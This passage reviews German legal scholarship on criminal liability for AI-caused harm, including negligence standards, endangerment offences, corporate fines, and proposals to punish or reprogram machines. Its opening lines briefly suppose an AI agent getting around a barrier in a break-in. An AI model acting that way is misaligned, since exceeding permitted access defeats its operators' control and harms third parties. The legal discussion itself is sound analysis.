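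Her objection applies to agents too. Every developer knows that an agent may get around a barrier, but this general knowledge doesn't show that they accepted a break-in. It would be different for anyone who learned in August what the agent had done and then let it run again with the same freedom.

### Is existing law enough?

Schäfer concludes that existing criminal law can by and large cope with AI, and that it leaves no serious responsibility gaps. The strength of his position is that it applies ordinary negligence to a decision people undoubtedly made, the decision to sell or use the system. As Schiemann summarises his standard, this is not negligent if:

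- extensive and suitable tests show that the system makes fewer errors than a human, or exceptionally the same number;
- it does at least as well as any technical alternative that also beats humans;
- the developers took every reasonable measure to reduce the risk.

If a qualified person could sensibly check each decision and this would add safety, Schäfer requires that check as well.

Gaede also sees fewer problems of proof than Ibold. He thinks the duty-breach connection generally exists when a manufacturer sells a system that falls short of the standard. This is plausible for the mammography update if the careful alternative was to keep using the old version, but the prosecution would still have to show that a mark would have saved the patient.

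Schäfer acknowledges only a narrow gap, which concerns people in a large organisation who carelessly contribute to a system but don't use it, sell it, or approve their own part for the next stage. He would accept their acquittal, because criminal law is not supposed to cover every wrong. Schiemann doubts that their conduct deserves punishment.

Beck is less comfortable with acquittals. She warns that if courts hardly ever punish anyone for serious harm involving AI, people may stop believing that the rules still apply, though she presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect. Compensation may not fully make up for the injury to the victim, and better regulation helps only in future cases. A criminal conviction expresses society's disapproval more strongly than either. But she opposes convicting whoever happened to make the last decision, and she leaves any fundamental redesign of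 criminal responsibility to the legislature.

### An offence of releasing dangerous systems

The most far-reaching proposal would extend strict liability from civil law to criminal law. Anyone who put an AI product on the market would be criminally liable if it caused harm, even if they had been careful. Ibold grants that this would be effective. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove a breach of duty or that the breach caused the harm, and manufacturers would have a reason to investigate risks beyond the legal minimum. But like Fateh-Moghadam, she considers it illegitimate to punish people for something the law allowed them to do. It would also violate the principle that there is no punishment without guilt, which German constitutional law bases partly on human dignity and which greater deterrence cannot outweigh.

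An endangerment offence, which punishes creating a danger whether or not anyone is hurt, is a more serious candidate for a new law. At present, if two developers skip the same test, only the one whose system kills a patient can be guilty of negligent killing. Punishing the careless release would remove this luck, along with the problem of proving that the death resulted from the breach of duty.

Ibold discusses several versions. The criminal law scholar Eric Hilgendorf has considered an offence of marketing dangerous products without sufficient safeguards. Anna Lohmann examined one limited to systems that keep learning in use, but rejected it as disproportionate. Both considered requiring that the product had caused harm. Georg Freund's proposal covers all products. It would allow up to five years in prison for people responsible for marketing a product that is liable, or strongly suspected,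 to injure or kill others unlawfully, and up to three years if they were merely negligent. He took the idea from the law on medicines.

The danger is hard to define. Any screening system will miss some tumours, so a broad offence could cover software that EU law expressly permits. Courts would have to read the offence narrowly to avoid that contradiction. Ibold thinks the legislature could constitutionally create such an offence, but she advises against it, partly because she doesn't regard AI products as inherently more dangerous than conventional ones. Schäfer and Schiemann are also sceptical, because the offence would criminalise much conduct long before any harm occurred.

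Their objections are weaker against an offence of breaking a specific safety rule, such as releasing medical software without a legally required test. Ibold would punish breaches of the AI Act too, but mainly with regulatory fines. If legislators want criminal penalties at all, she would reserve them for practices the Act bans outright.

### Sanctions for companies

Ibold prefers to address the problem of many hands by holding the company itself liable. A company decides how to divide its work, and it profits from selling software that nobody fully understands. It should not benefit when this makes individual fault impossible to prove.

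Under section 30 OWiG, a company can be fined only if someone in a leading position committed an offence, which can be a failure to supervise. Raising the maximum fines alone doesn't remove that requirement. Ibold recommends the model of European competition law, under which a company can be fined if anyone acting for it breached a duty intentionally or negligently. The authority doesn't have to identify that person, and the company can't avoid liability by showing that employees ignored its internal rules. The draft AI Act that she worked from set maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices, but left the conditions for imposing them to national law.

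In the mammography case, this model would allow the manufacturer to be fined for the missing test without proof of which employee skipped it or proof that the test would have saved the patient. It would not allow a fine if the manufacturer's staff had all been careful.

Supporters of true criminal punishment for companies could add, borrowing Beck's point about convictions, that a fine looks like a cost of doing business, while a criminal judgment expresses blame. Ibold replies that a company cannot act or be guilty in the sense that criminal law requires, and that large fines deter without being called criminal punishment. Her reply is convincing on prevention but weaker for relatives who want a court to say that the company wronged the patient, though a reasoned decision imposing a fine can publicly record what the company failed to do.

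### Punishing the machine

Lasse Ferdinand Quarck argues in his 2025 dissertation that legislators should make "strong" AI, with abilities equal to a human's, criminally responsible as an "e-person". He expects such AI to be decades away. If it causes harm even though everyone behind it took care, he sees a legal vacuum that would erode trust in the law. He argues that punishment would fill this vacuum, and that reprogramming could reform a machine more thoroughly than prison reforms a person.

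Spilgies objects that Quarck merely asserts the need for punishment, and that the same argument would require the state to punish small children who hurt someone. A machine's behaviour could damage public trust in the law only if people saw the machine as capable of defying the law, and at present they don't. Spilgies also finds Quarck inconsistent about control. Quarck relies on programming to dismiss fears of dangerous AI, treats the machine's choices as undetermined when arguing that it can be guilty, and then relies on programming again to reform it. Near the end, Quarck doubts whether a sanction against AI would be a criminal punishment at all and considers other kinds of measures, which Spilgies thinks undermines the dissertation's main claim.

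Lisa Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Criminal Law for Machines", 2025) is more cautious about guilt. She accepts that today's AI differs too much from humans to commit crimes, but sees a "retribution gap", an unmet human wish to see the machine punished. She proposes compulsory reprogramming by the manufacturer or the state, under a kind of disciplinary law that would not count as punishment. Schiemann (2026), in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, doubts that people have this wish. She adds that disciplinary law protects institutions against misconduct by their own members, a purpose that fits software poorly. She finds more promise in another idea that Möllenbeck mentions, liability rules combined with a right of control.

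Beck considers punishing machines politically unthinkable for the foreseeable future. She refers readers to page 65 of Gaede's book for the debate but does not report his position.

Reprogramming may well be the right response to a dangerous system, but the law can require it without deciding whether the system deserves blame. Manufacturers already have a duty to correct defective software, and an authority can order a correction for safety reasons.
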